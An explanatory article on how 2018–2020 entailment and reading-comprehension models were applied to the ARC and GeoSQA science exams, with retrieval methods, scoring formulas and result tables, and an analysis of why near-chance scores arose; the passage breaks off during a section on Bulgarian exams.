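# How entailment and reading-comprehension models transfer to science exam questions, and what near-chance scores show

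## What do entailment and reading-comprehension models learn to do, and what do science exams ask?

Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, measure progress mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of language problems with known answers. Researchers train a model on one part and test it on another part that they held back. By 2018, models were scoring very well on benchmarks for judging whether one text supports another and for answering questions from a passage. Research groups in the United States and China then tried such models on school science exams, where several scored about as well as guessing would. The meaning of that result depends a good deal on what the models were trained to do and what the exams required.

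### Judging whether one text supports another

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. This task is also called natural language inference, or NLI. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their paid online workers an example of each label. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." If the caption is true, the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must also be true, so the label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false, so the label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may be true or false, so the label is neutral.

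Workers on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) relied on a photo caption and their knowledge of the world, so a hypothesis counts as entailed when an ordinary reader would accept it, a looser standard than logical proof. Some labels also rest on convention. A boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both sentences are about the same boat, and Bowman and colleagues used photo captions largely to resolve this kind of ambiguity. When five people labeled each of about 57,000 pairs, at least three agreed on 98% of them, but all five agreed on only 58%. A model's accuracy on SNLI is how often it matches the majority label.

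Captions describe visible scenes in short, plain sentences. To get more varied language, Williams, Nangia and Bowman repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). Their corpus, MultiNLI, is relevant here mainly as the source of a Chinese training set.

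That set belongs to XNLI, a benchmark in 15 languages. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) collected new English pairs and paid professional translators to put them into the other languages, but used these pairs only for development and testing. For training, they machine-translated the English training pairs of MultiNLI. An entailment model trained on the Chinese part of XNLI has therefore learned from machine-translated Chinese, much of it about American subjects. Translation can also spoil a label. In one pair, the English word "upright" followed from "standing", but the translator rendered it as "sitting upright", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Conneau and colleagues thought such cases were rare. But their formal check covered English and French examples from the professional translations, so it is little evidence that the labels survived machine translation into Chinese.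 Their model reached 67.0% in Chinese when trained on the translated data, against 73.7% in English.

A second Chinese dataset, LCQMC, is a question-matching dataset rather than an entailment dataset, although a model trained on it later served as an entailment model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) gathered pairs of questions from Baidu Knows, a Chinese question-and-answer website, and had annotators judge whether both askers wanted the same thing. For example, a question from someone who must replace a lost phone matches a request for advice on buying a new phone, because the same answer would satisfy both. This relation is symmetric, whereas entailment runs one way: "dogs are running in a field" entails "animals are outdoors", but not the reverse. The best model got 83.4% on a test set with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. A good score on LCQMC is evidence that a model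 can spot equivalent requests, but weaker evidence that it can decide whether a textbook sentence supports a claim.

SciTail is the dataset closest to the exams. To build it, Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018) turned multiple-choice science questions and their correct answers into statements, such as that stems carry water to the rest of the plant through a system of tubes. They paired these statements with premises, which are sentences retrieved from the web. A sentence about water moving through thin, hollow tubes in the wood tissue supports the example statement. An instruction to cut a stem and insert it into tubing under water does not support it, although the two share several words. SciTail has only two labels, entails and neutral, because contradictions were very rare in a pilot round. The best model Khot and colleagues tested reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for always choosing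 the more common label. The dataset includes only questions for which a single retrieved sentence was enough to support the right answer, which excluded about 43% of those annotated.

### Marking the answer in a passage

A reading-comprehension model receives a passage and a question and returns an answer. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), the best-known benchmark of the period, the answer is always a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of the passage. In an example from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the passage mentions that precipitation falls under gravity, the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the correct span is "gravity". Online workers wrote the questions while looking at the passage and highlighted the answer in it, so the passage contains the answer by design.

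BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows how a model can pick a span. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, feed the question and the passage in together, and the network computes for each passage word *i* a vector T<sub>i</sub> that reflects the word and everything around it, the question included. Training on SQuAD adds two further vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at word *i* is

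P<sub>i</sub> = exp(S·T<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(S·T<sub>j</sub>),

with the sum running over all words of the passage, and the same formula with E gives the end. A span from word *i* to word *j* gets the score S·T<sub>i</sub> + E·T<sub>j</sub>, and the model returns the span with the highest score whose end does not come before its start. Such a model can only point. If no stretch of the passage answers the question, this version of it will still mark one.

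DuReader, a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, is less suited to span selection. He, Liu and colleagues (2017) took real queries from the search engine Baidu, such as why fire engines are red or whether wisdom teeth have to come out. They attached up to five whole documents to each query and paid workers to write answers in their own words. The answers average about 70 words, and roughly 40% of the questions call for opinions. He and colleagues warned that span selection was unlikely to work well because the wording of many answers differs greatly from anything in the documents, but they still used span models as baselines. A span model trained on DuReader learns from spans that only approximate the answers people wrote.

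The following table sets the source benchmarks side by side, with sizes from the papers that introduced them.

| Source benchmark | Task | Language | Size | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment, three labels | English | 570,152 pairs | Photo captions; workers wrote the hypotheses |
| XNLI | Entailment, three labels | 15 languages, including Chinese | 7,500 development and test pairs per language; 392,702 training pairs from MultiNLI | English speech and writing in several genres; human translation for testing, machine translation for training |
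| LCQMC | Same intent or not (question pairs) | Chinese | 260,068 pairs | Users' questions on Baidu Knows |
| SciTail | Entailment, two labels | English | 27,026 pairs | Science questions and web sentences |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension, answer is a span | English | 107,785 questions on 536 articles | Wikipedia; workers wrote the questions |
| DuReader | Reading comprehension, answer in free wording | Chinese | 200,000 questions, 420,000 answers, 1 million documents | Baidu queries, web pages and user-written answers |

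### Pretraining, fine-tuning and transfer

Most of these datasets are too small for a model to learn a language from. Pretraining addresses this by first training the model on a large amount of unlabelled text. BERT was pretrained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all. Its main task was to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Its second task was to tell whether one sentence followed another in the original document.

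Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network by adding a single output layer and training the whole network further on a labelled dataset, which took a few hours at most on one graphics processor. For entailment, the new layer assigns a probability to each label, and for SQuAD it consists of the vectors S and E. Transfer means using what a model learned on one dataset to do better on another, and fine-tuning a pretrained model is one example. Applying a model fine-tuned on XNLI to a geography exam is a much harder case, because the exam differs from XNLI in nearly every respect.

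In 2018 Devlin and colleagues reported that a group of BERT models working together scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 91.2 for people. F1 gives partial credit for overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the reference answer. On MultiNLI, BERT reached 86.7% accuracy. A reader in 2018 could reasonably have taken these scores to mean that machines read short English texts about as well as people do. Some models tested on science exams, including those in the ARC experiments published some months before BERT, used older designs without pretraining like BERT's.

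All these scores come from test questions that resemble the training questions. Data are out of domain for a model when they differ from its training data in subject, style or task. Williams and colleagues built MultiNLI partly to measure how such a difference affects accuracy. Only five of its ten genres appear in the training set. ESIM, one of the strongest entailment models of 2017, scored 72.3% on new examples from those five genres and 72.1% on the other five, so the change of genre made almost no difference. But the same model, trained on MultiNLI and tested on the photo captions of SNLI, scored 60.7%, compared with 86.7% when it had trained on SNLI itself. Accuracy fell by 26 points even though the language and the three labels were the same and the data were collected in a nearly identical way. Khot and colleagues also found that training on SNLI brought no improvement on SciTail,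 a set of science questions, although SNLI is some twenty times larger. It is hard to predict from a description of two datasets how well a skill learned on one will transfer to the other, so transfer has to be measured.

### The two exam sets

Exams attracted researchers because teachers and examiners had written them for people, independently of any benchmark.

The American set is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) assembled 7,787 multiple-choice science questions for grades 3 to 9 (roughly ages 8 to 13). About two thirds came from an unnamed content partner, and most of the rest from state and national tests. None needs a diagram. Nearly all have four options, though a few have three or five. Clark and colleagues divided the questions into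 an Easy Set of 5,197 and a Challenge Set of the 2,590 that two simple word-matching methods both got wrong. The split has little to do with school level, since eighth-grade questions make up about 41% of each set.

A typical Challenge question is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", with luster, mass, weight and hardness as the options. A ten-year-old who knows that luster is how a surface shines will get it right. A program searching for a sentence that states the answer will probably find none, and the wrong answer "hardness" appears near "mineral" unusually often. Other questions ask what happens to a rocket's mass and weight once it escapes Earth's gravity, which plants can result from crossing two kinds of pea, or how Earth's orbit would have to differ if the Sun were larger. Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 Challenge questions by the knowledge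 and reasoning involved, though they admit that such sorting is subjective. Some questions needed only a definition or a basic fact, while others required linking several facts in a chain or imagining a change to the world.

GeoSQA, the Chinese set, contains high-school-level questions that Huang, Shen and colleagues (2019) collected from the Gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, and from mock versions of it. After they removed near-duplicates and poorly annotated scenarios, 1,981 scenarios and 4,110 questions remained. Each scenario is a short text with a diagram, often a map or a chart, followed by one to five questions on topics such as climate, farming, transport or city planning. Each question has four options and exactly one right answer.

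Language models of the time could not read diagrams, so Huang and colleagues had 30 undergraduates with excellent school records in geography describe the diagrams in words. The descriptions had to include everything relevant to any of the answer options, and the annotators could not add their own conclusions. Three senior annotators then rated the descriptions, and the team dropped any scenario whose description was incomplete, favoured one option or included inferences. These checks make it less likely that a model failed only because the text left out information in the diagram.

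Even a perfect description of the scenario would not contain the answer. Suppose a map shows a river, a railway and the direction of the prevailing wind, and a pupil must choose which of four sites a town should use for a polluting factory. The pupil has to recall that smoke travels downwind and waste travels downstream, which the scenario doesn't mention, and then use the map to find the site that is downwind and downstream of the houses. SQuAD questions never require this, because the passages contain the answers. Entailment benchmarks do draw on background knowledge, but they supply the premise that the judgment depends on.

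The two exam sets also differ in how closely they match the models' training data. Clark and colleagues used entailment models trained on an extended version of SciTail, and they gave their SQuAD-trained reading model further training on science questions, so their models were hardly "out of domain" in subject. The term fits the models tested on GeoSQA much better, because they were trained on XNLI, LCQMC and DuReader, none of which has anything to do with geography exams. Neither exam set comes with a premise or passage that contains the answer, so researchers had to find one before they could use these models.

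## How is such a model made to answer a multiple-choice question?

For each option, a search engine looks through a large text collection, called the corpus, for sentences related to the question and that option. These sentences serve as the missing premise or passage for the entailment or reading model. Clark and colleagues searched the ARC Corpus, 14 million science-related sentences they collected from the web. Huang and colleagues tested every method on GeoSQA with two corpora: about 15,000 sentences from two high-school geography textbooks, and the million articles of the Chinese Wikipedia.

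### Answering from search scores or word association

A program can also answer without a trained reading model. *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2016) describes two simple methods that formed part of a system scoring 71.3% on New York's fourth-grade science exams, excluding questions with diagrams. The same two methods later separated ARC's Easy Set from its Challenge Set.

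The search solver, usually called IR (information retrieval), sends the question and one option to the search engine as a single query. It takes the engine's score for the highest-ranked sentence that shares at least one content word with the question and at least one with the option. It repeats this for every option and picks the one with the highest score. The score depends mostly on how many words the sentence shares with the query, and rare words count for more. For "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", the solver finds "Air pressure is measured with a barometer" and correctly picks pressure. On the mineral question it finds no such sentence, even in 280 gigabytes of web text.

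The co-occurrence solver measures how strongly the words of an option are associated with the words of the question. Its measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur within ten words of each other in the corpus, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if x and y were unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "barometer" occurs in one window of text in 100,000 and "pressure" in one in 1,000. By chance, they would appear together in one window in 100 million. If they actually appear together in one in a million, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is about 4.6, using natural logarithms. The solver computes PMI for single words, runs of two or three words, and word pairs with a gap between them. It averages the PMI over all pairings of a term from the question with a term from the option,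 and chooses the option with the highest average.

PMI mostly captures a question's topic and very little of what the question asks. In the mineral question, the words "just by looking at it" do little to offset the link between "mineral" and "hardness". Another ARC question asks which item is *not* made from a material grown in nature. The answer is a plastic spoon, and one of the wrong options is a cotton shirt. Words associated with growing things will tend to raise the shirt's score, and the "not" can't reverse that association.

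### The entailment route

An entailment model needs a statement to judge, so the program first turns the question and an option into one. Under Clark and colleagues' rule, the program deletes stock exam phrases such as "of the following", replaces the question word with a blank unless the question already has a blank, and puts the option in the blank. This works for "Plants produce ____". But in an example they give, putting the answer "one" into "How many times does Earth rotate on its axis in one day?" produces a statement beginning "One many times does Earth rotate". The rule, applied literally, turns the mineral question into "Luster property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it."

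In SciTail, by contrast, Khot and colleagues converted every question by hand. Automatic conversion can also be better than the ARC rule, which is much cruder than the converter Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) describe in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*. Their rule-based converter used a full grammatical analysis of each question. On questions about news, films, Wikipedia articles and English exam passages, graders gave its grammar 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for sentences that people wrote. Its completeness score was within 0.3 points of people's, so a careful converter loses some fluency but little of the content. Questions with "which" are the hardest to convert. Demszky and colleagues suggest that this is because a program must decide which of the words after "which" to keep and where to put them.

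Questions that tell a story cause a different problem. One ARC question describes Emily stirring a cup of tea until the spoon becomes warm, then asks how the heat got to the spoon. If the whole text becomes the statement, a sentence about conduction has to support the claim that Emily made tea. *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge* (Musa, Wang and colleagues, 2018) therefore builds the statement from the last sentence alone and moves the earlier ones to the premise. This change usually raised accuracy on the development questions but usually lowered it on the test questions.

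Next, the program searches for premises. Checking all 14 million sentences with the entailment model would take too much computation, so Clark and colleagues queried a search engine with the question and the option. They kept only sentences that contained the option and dropped those that were noisy, contained a negation or were longer than 300 characters. Then they pooled the results for all the options and kept the eight sentences with the highest search scores.

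Pooling can leave an answer option without a premise. If none of the sentences found for "luster" ranks among the top eight, luster cannot be chosen, however accurate the entailment model is. Musa and colleagues also point out that, according to the search engine's documentation, scores from different queries are not meant to be compared. They got better results by keeping a fixed number of sentences for each option.

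Many of the sentences that survive will be irrelevant. While building SciTail, Khot and colleagues found that only 16.6% of the sentences retrieved for a correct answer supported it well enough, even for questions that a single sentence could answer. The entailment model has to reject the rest, which can mislead it because the search selected them for sharing words with the statement. Decomposable Attention, one of the entailment models that Clark and colleagues applied to ARC, made this mistake in the SciTail experiments. It judged that a sentence about precipitation falling as rain when it is not cold enough supported the claim that precipitation commonly occurs along a cold front.

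For each premise p and statement h<sub>a</sub>, the model returns a score e(p, h<sub>a</sub>), which can be read as the probability that p supports h<sub>a</sub>. An option's score is that of its best sentence, and the program returns the option with the highest score:

answer = argmax<sub>a</sub> max<sub>p ∈ P(a)</sub> e(p, h<sub>a</sub>),

where P(a) is the set of sentences that the search found for option a and that survived the filtering. The table applies this formula to the mineral question, with one sentence per option. The sentences and scores are invented for illustration.

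| Option | Retrieved sentence (invented) | Entailment score (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Luster (correct) | Luster describes how the surface of a mineral reflects light. | 0.21 |
| Mass | A balance is used to determine the mass of a mineral sample. | 0.17 |
| Weight | The weight of a mineral depends on gravity. | 0.09 |
| Hardness | Hardness is a property of a mineral that can be determined with a scratch test. | 0.34 |

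The program answers "hardness" because that sentence shares the most wording with the statement. A person would take the same sentence as evidence *against* hardness, since a scratch test requires more than looking. But the formula uses only the degree of support for each option, so it can't count evidence against one, and SciTail has no contradiction label from which a model could learn the difference.

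All four scores in the table are also below one half, so on a SciTail-style test the model would label every pair neutral and might well be right each time. The exam program still has to choose an option, so it picks the one with the highest score. The training does not make the order of these scores meaningful. An entailment model learns to label one pair at a time, and every statement in SciTail comes from a correct answer, so the model is never trained to score a right option above a wrong one. By contrast, the BERT set-up in *QASC* (2019), the paper introducing a later science question set, normalizes the scores across all the options and trains the model on the result.

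Taking the best single sentence also rules out combining facts. To get from the luster sentence to the answer, one needs the further fact that looking at something means seeing the light it reflects. Even if the search finds both facts, the program scores each sentence alone. An obvious remedy is to join the sentences into one premise and ask for a single judgment:

score(a) = e(p<sub>1</sub> p<sub>2</sub> … p<sub>n</sub>, h<sub>a</sub>).

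*Repurposing Entailment for Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks* (Trivedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) compares the two rules and finds neither satisfactory. In its example, two sentences together show that Facebook was launched in Cambridge, while another almost states that the launch was in Silicon Valley. The best-sentence rule picks Silicon Valley because no single sentence supports Cambridge. Joining everything gives the model the two useful sentences along with the misleading one, which weakens its support for Cambridge. It also gives the model a paragraph, although the large entailment datasets consist mostly of sentence pairs. The problem is worse on science questions, as Trivedi and colleagues note about a related question set, because the search fetches as many sentences for each wrong option as for the right one.

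### The reading route

A reading-comprehension model can take the question as it stands, so nobody has to turn it into a statement. Clark and colleagues used BiDAF, a span-selecting model that did well on SQuAD before BERT appeared. They joined the sentences retrieved for all the options into one paragraph, and BiDAF selected the span that best answered the question. BiDAF is not given the options, so the program must then match the span to one of them.

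Khot and colleagues had considered span models out of scope for science exams because the correct option may not occur as a phrase in the retrieved text. The same problem affects BiDAF's extra training on science questions, which come with a correct option but no marked span. The ARC team followed the way Khashabi, Khot and colleagues had adapted BiDAF in *Question Answering as Global Reasoning over Semantic Abstractions* (2018). That method created training spans automatically by listing every stretch of text within a sentence that was at most two words longer than the correct option and keeping the ones most similar to it. If the text does not state the answer, the most similar stretch may be a poor answer, but the model still trains on it.

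To match a span with an option, Clark and colleagues reduced words to their dictionary forms, dropped function words such as "the" and "of", and computed the share of the option's remaining words that the span contains. With W(a) for the option's words and W(s) for the span's,

overlap(a, s) = |W(a) ∩ W(s)| / |W(a)|.

In the mineral question every option is a single word, so each overlap is either 0 or 1. Suppose the paragraph consists of the four invented sentences in the table above. If BiDAF marks "luster", the program gets the question right. If it marks "hardness", perhaps because that sentence contains "property" and "determined", the program gets it wrong. BiDAF could also mark "how the surface of a mineral reflects light". This span defines luster and fairly describes what a person sees by looking, but it contains none of the four options, so every overlap is 0 and the program does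 no better than guessing.

Huang and colleagues matched spans to options with cosine similarity between bags of words. A bag of words is a list of how often each word occurs in a text, without regard to order. If a<sub>w</sub> and s<sub>w</sub> are the counts of word w in the option and the span,

cos(a, s) = Σ<sub>w</sub> a<sub>w</sub>s<sub>w</sub> / ( √Σ<sub>w</sub> a<sub>w</sub>² · √Σ<sub>w</sub> s<sub>w</sub>² ).

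The cosine is 0 when the option and the span share no words, and 1 when they contain the same words in the same proportions. If no word repeats, an option with n words, m of them in the span, has an overlap of m/n and a cosine proportional to m/√n. Among options with the same overlap, the cosine therefore favours longer ones.

ARC's rocket question shows the limits of both measures. Suppose the model marks a span that gives the correct answer, that the mass will stay the same but the weight will change. If we count only the content words (mass, weight, stay, same, change), the two measures give the following results.

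| Option | Overlap | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and weight both change | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Mass and weight both stay the same | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Mass stays the same, weight changes (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mass changes, weight stays the same | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With ARC's measure, the perfect span produces a four-way tie. The cosine eliminates two options but cannot separate the correct one from its reverse, which uses the same words in a different order. A better reading model could not fix this, because the information is lost after the model has chosen its span.

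### How the GeoSQA versions differ

For the entailment models, Huang and colleagues retrieved six sentences per option and joined them into one premise, following the joined-premise rule rather than ARC's best-sentence rule. They used the question combined with the option as the hypothesis, without converting it into a statement, although the hypotheses in XNLI are mostly statements. The mismatch with the training data is greater for the model trained on LCQMC's question pairs, because they used its score for how well two questions match as a measure of how well six textbook sentences support an answer.

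The reading model, a version of BERT trained on DuReader, received a passage that also included six retrieved sentences for each option. Because DuReader's answers are long, such a model may well mark a long stretch of text as its answer, which is more likely to contain words from several options.

GeoSQA questions also come with a scenario, and Huang and colleagues ran each entailment and reading model with and without it. With the scenario, the premise or passage included its text and the written description of the diagram. Otherwise, it contained only the retrieved sentences. A model answering the polluting-factory question without the scenario has no information about the river, the wind or the houses. The scenario supplies these facts, but the model has to pick them out of a longer text.

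The search query included the scenario text in both settings. The queries for a question's four options therefore share most of their words and may return many of the same sentences, so the model has little to distinguish the options. The PMI solver avoids this problem because it compares only the question with the option, but it has no access to the scenario.

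## How did these models score on science exams?

On GeoSQA, where guessing scores 25%, all 24 scores that Huang and colleagues published in 2019 lie between 23.01% and 26.22%. The entailment and reading models that Clark and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 24% to 27% on ARC's Challenge Set, which is also about what guessing scores, but 50% to 59% on its Easy Set. In two studies of school exams in other languages, models trained on English reading questions did clearly better than guessing. All of these results date from 2018 to 2020, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested.

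### GeoSQA

Huang and colleagues tested five trained models. Three were trained on XNLI, namely ESIM, BERT and DIIN, which compares two texts word by word. BiMPM, another word-by-word network, was trained on LCQMC's question pairs, and a second BERT was trained on DuReader as a reading-comprehension model. Each model has four exam scores, one for each combination of corpus and scenario setting, while the IR and PMI solvers have one score per corpus.

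| Method | Source benchmark | Scenario | Textbooks (%) | Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR | None | In the search query | 25.24 | 25.14 |
| PMI | None | No | 26.22 | 25.19 |
| ESIM | XNLI | No | 25.85 | 25.41 |
| ESIM | XNLI | Yes | 24.34 | 24.41 |
| DIIN | XNLI | No | 24.15 | 25.20 |
| DIIN | XNLI | Yes | 25.11 | 24.89 |
| BERT (entailment) | XNLI | No | 24.29 | 24.17 |
| BERT (entailment) | XNLI | Yes | 24.97 | 24.68 |
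| BiMPM | LCQMC | No | 24.13 | 24.51 |
| BiMPM | LCQMC | Yes | 24.76 | 23.81 |
| BERT (reading) | DuReader | No | 24.81 | 24.78 |
| BERT (reading) | DuReader | Yes | 23.66 | 23.01 |

Of the 20 trained-model scores, 16 are below 25%, and their overall average is 24.5%. PMI, which involves no training, has the highest score in the table. If the scores cover all 4,110 questions, PMI with the textbooks got about 50 more right than guessing would on average, and the lowest-scoring run got about 80 fewer. Huang and colleagues wrote that almost all the methods performed much like random guessing, but they gave no significance test for the highest and lowest scores.

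A better record on entailment benchmarks did not lead to visibly higher scores on GeoSQA. BERT was far ahead of ESIM on MultiNLI, the English source of XNLI's training data, but its entailment scores on GeoSQA run from 24.17% to 24.97%, while ESIM's run from 24.34% to 25.85%. Huang and colleagues did not report their models' scores on XNLI, LCQMC or DuReader, so the exact drop for each model is unknown. The choice of corpus also made little difference. The average over all methods was 24.8% with two textbooks and 24.6% with a million encyclopedia articles.

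Adding the scenario raised only four of the ten scores and lowered the other six, even though many of the questions depend on facts in it. The largest gain was 0.96 points, for DIIN with the textbooks, and the largest loss was 1.77 points, for the reading model with Wikipedia. On average the scores fell by about 0.4 points. This result is more informative than the low scores, because a model that made even modest use of the facts in the scenario should have gained something from them, and none of the five consistently gained more than a fraction of a point.

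Some GeoSQA questions were nearly impossible for any method that depends on text search, because their options are only labels for objects in the diagram, such as sites on a map, and searching for a label will rarely find anything useful. *When Retriever-Reader Meets Scenario-Based Multiple-Choice Questions* (2021), which reused GeoSQA, left these questions out and kept 3,910 of the 4,110. But 200 questions are too few to explain the result. A model that got all of them wrong and still scored 25% overall would have been right on only 26.3% of the remaining questions.

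### How the Challenge Set was selected

Clark and colleagues reported separate scores for ARC's Challenge and Easy Sets, and how they divided the questions affects the scores on both. The Challenge Set consists of the questions that two word-matching programs, the IR and PMI solvers, both got wrong with the 280-gigabyte web corpus. They presented failure by both solvers as a practical approximation to "hard".

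Both solvers were wrong on the same 33% of the questions. If they had been guessing independently on four-option questions, both would have been wrong on about 56% (three quarters of three quarters). The filter therefore set aside a minority of questions that both solvers missed, even though they often answer correctly.

The table gives the test scores. A system earned one point for a right answer, or 1/k of a point for a k-way tie that included the right answer. Guessing earns 25.02% rather than 25% because a few questions have three or five options. The last column is calculated from the published scores, as explained below.

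| System | Type | Challenge (%) | Easy (%) | All test questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR, web corpus | Search; used for the filter | 1.02 | 74.48 | 50.2 |
| PMI, web corpus | Word association; used for the filter | 2.03 | 77.82 | 52.8 |
| IR, ARC Corpus | Search | 20.26 | 62.55 | 48.6 |
| TupleInference | Matching of short extracted facts | 23.83 | 60.81 | 48.6 |
| DecompAttn | Entailment | 24.34 | 58.27 | 47.1 |
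| Guessing | | 25.02 | 25.02 | 25.0 |
| DGEM-OpenIE | Entailment | 26.41 | 57.45 | 47.2 |
| BiDAF | Reading comprehension | 26.54 | 50.11 | 42.3 |
| TableILP | Reasoning over tables of facts | 26.97 | 36.15 | 33.1 |
| DGEM | Entailment | 27.11 | 58.97 | 48.4 |

DecompAttn is the Decomposable Attention model. DGEM (Decomposed Graph Entailment Model) splits the statement into phrases and the relations between them, then checks how well the premise supports each part. DGEM-OpenIE is a variant that doesn't need a proprietary parser, so Clark and colleagues could release it publicly. No system did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set, given their 95% interval of ±2.5 points.

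The two solvers used to filter the Challenge Set score almost nothing on it by design, and their few points come from ties. The filter also puts some other systems at a disadvantage. When Clark and colleagues gave the IR solver the ARC Corpus in place of the web corpus, it scored 20.26%, below the score expected from guessing. They suspected that some of the wrong options that had misled it in the web corpus also appeared in the ARC Corpus. In *KG²*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2018) searched Google for each Challenge question with each of its options and chose the option with the most hits, which scored only 21.58%.

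The entailment and reading models work on sentences found by a search similar to the IR solver's, so they tend to fail on the same questions. A system that got half of all ARC questions right, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the two solvers' mistakes, would score about 50% on both the Challenge Set and the Easy Set. A system whose answers always matched the IR solver's would score close to zero on the Challenge Set, however well it did elsewhere. DGEM falls between these extremes, with 27% on the Challenge Set and 59% on the Easy Set. Most of the questions it got right were ones that at least one of the two solvers had also answered correctly.

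Some questions may be hard for any program, so shared search is probably not the whole explanation. TableILP is a partial check because it uses tables of science facts instead of retrieved sentences. Its two scores are only 9 points apart, compared with 24 to 42 points for the other systems outside the filter. This fits the idea that the search step links the other systems to the filter. But TableILP's tables covered few of the topics, and it got only 36% of the Easy questions right, which left little room for its score to fall on harder ones.

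### The score on all ARC questions

Combining the two sets largely undoes the selection. The test portion has 1,172 Challenge questions and 2,376 Easy questions. If C and E are a system's scores on the two sets, its score on all 3,548 questions is

pooled score = (1,172 × C + 2,376 × E) / 3,548.

DGEM scored 27.11% on the 1,172 Challenge questions in the test portion and 58.97% on the 2,376 Easy questions, which combine to about 1,719 points out of 3,548, or 48%. The same calculation gives about 42% for BiDAF and 49% for plain search with the ARC Corpus. Challenge questions make up 33% of both the test portion and the full collection, so these figures are good estimates of how the systems did on ARC's questions as a whole, before Clark and colleagues divided them into the two sets.

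On that measure, DGEM got nearly twice as many questions right as guessing would. The near-chance result comes from the one-third of the collection that the filter selected. Saying only that the best models of 2018 scored no better than guessing on grade-school science is therefore misleading about what they could do on an ordinary exam of this kind.

The pooled scores give little evidence that entailment training helped. DGEM and plain search, both using the ARC Corpus, scored within a fifth of a percentage point of each other overall. DGEM earned about 80 more points than search on the Challenge questions and about 85 fewer on the Easy ones. Part of this difference comes from how the Challenge questions were chosen, because one of the programs used to select them closely resembles plain search. PMI, which only counted words, did best overall at 52.8%, although it had a much larger corpus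 than the neural models.

Unlike ARC's Challenge set, GeoSQA was not filtered for questions that programs had failed, so Huang and colleagues' near-chance scores describe the whole collection. Plain search got about a quarter of GeoSQA's questions right, compared with almost half of ARC's test questions. The failure on GeoSQA is therefore broader, and ARC's Challenge score needs a note explaining how its questions were selected.

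Scores on the Challenge Set began to rise within months. Zhang and colleagues reached 31.70% in 2018 with their own system, and Musa and colleagues cited a best score of 42.32% that September.

### Adapted models and direct transfer

People often summarize the ARC result by saying that leading SQuAD and SNLI models failed on school science. This summary goes back to the original paper, whose abstract describes the neural baselines as leading models from those two tasks. Zhang and colleagues repeated the description the same year. On its ARC web page, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2, 2018) also called Decomposable Attention a top performer on SNLI and BiDAF a top performer on SQuAD.

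This is accurate about the models' designs but misleading about their training. A neural network's design determines which calculations it performs, and training sets the numbers used in them, so the same design trained on different data is, for practical purposes, a different model. Clark and colleagues trained both entailment models on the extended SciTail rather than on SNLI, and BiDAF was trained on SQuAD and then on science questions.

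The entailment models had also shown some skill on this material. DGEM was the model that reached 77.3% on SciTail's own test, where Khot and colleagues found that Decomposable Attention scored 72.3%. (A simple model based on word overlap got 70.6%, so Decomposable Attention's advantage over it was small.)

GeoSQA tested direct transfer, while ARC tested models that researchers had adapted to school science. Unfamiliar subject matter is therefore a poor explanation for the ARC models' Challenge scores. Those scores also don't show how an entailment model trained only on SNLI would have done, because Clark and colleagues did not report on one.

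Training on XNLI, LCQMC or DuReader was not enough for models to answer GeoSQA questions with the methods Huang and colleagues used. They did not fine-tune any model on GeoSQA, so their results don't show whether the same networks would have learned to answer these questions from a few thousand geography examples.

### Exams in other languages

Direct transfer sometimes worked in part. In *Beyond English-Only Reading Comprehension*, Hardalov, Koychev and Nakov (2019) collected 2,633 Bulgarian multiple-choice questions on biology, philosophy, geography and history. Most came from twelfth-grade national exams, and 412 came from online history quizzes. They excluded questions that required a picture, a calculation or putting events in order. They took a version of BERT pretrained on 104 languages and fine-tuned it on RACE, a set of about 88,000 English reading questions for middle- and high-school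 pupils, each with a passage and four options. The model had no training on Bulgarian exam questions.

The questions had no passages, so the program searched the Bulgarian Wikipedia with the question and each option in turn. For a passage p, a question q and an option a, the model computes a score s(p, q, a). The program converts the scores of all the options into probabilities,

Pr(a | p, q) = exp(s(p, q, a)) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(s(p, q, b)),

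where b runs over the options. It then adds up each option's probabilities over all the passages and picks the option with the highest total. ARC's entailment models scored each option separately and kept only the best sentence. Here, training on RACE pushes the model to rank the right option above the wrong ones, and a passage found for one option can count for or against the others.

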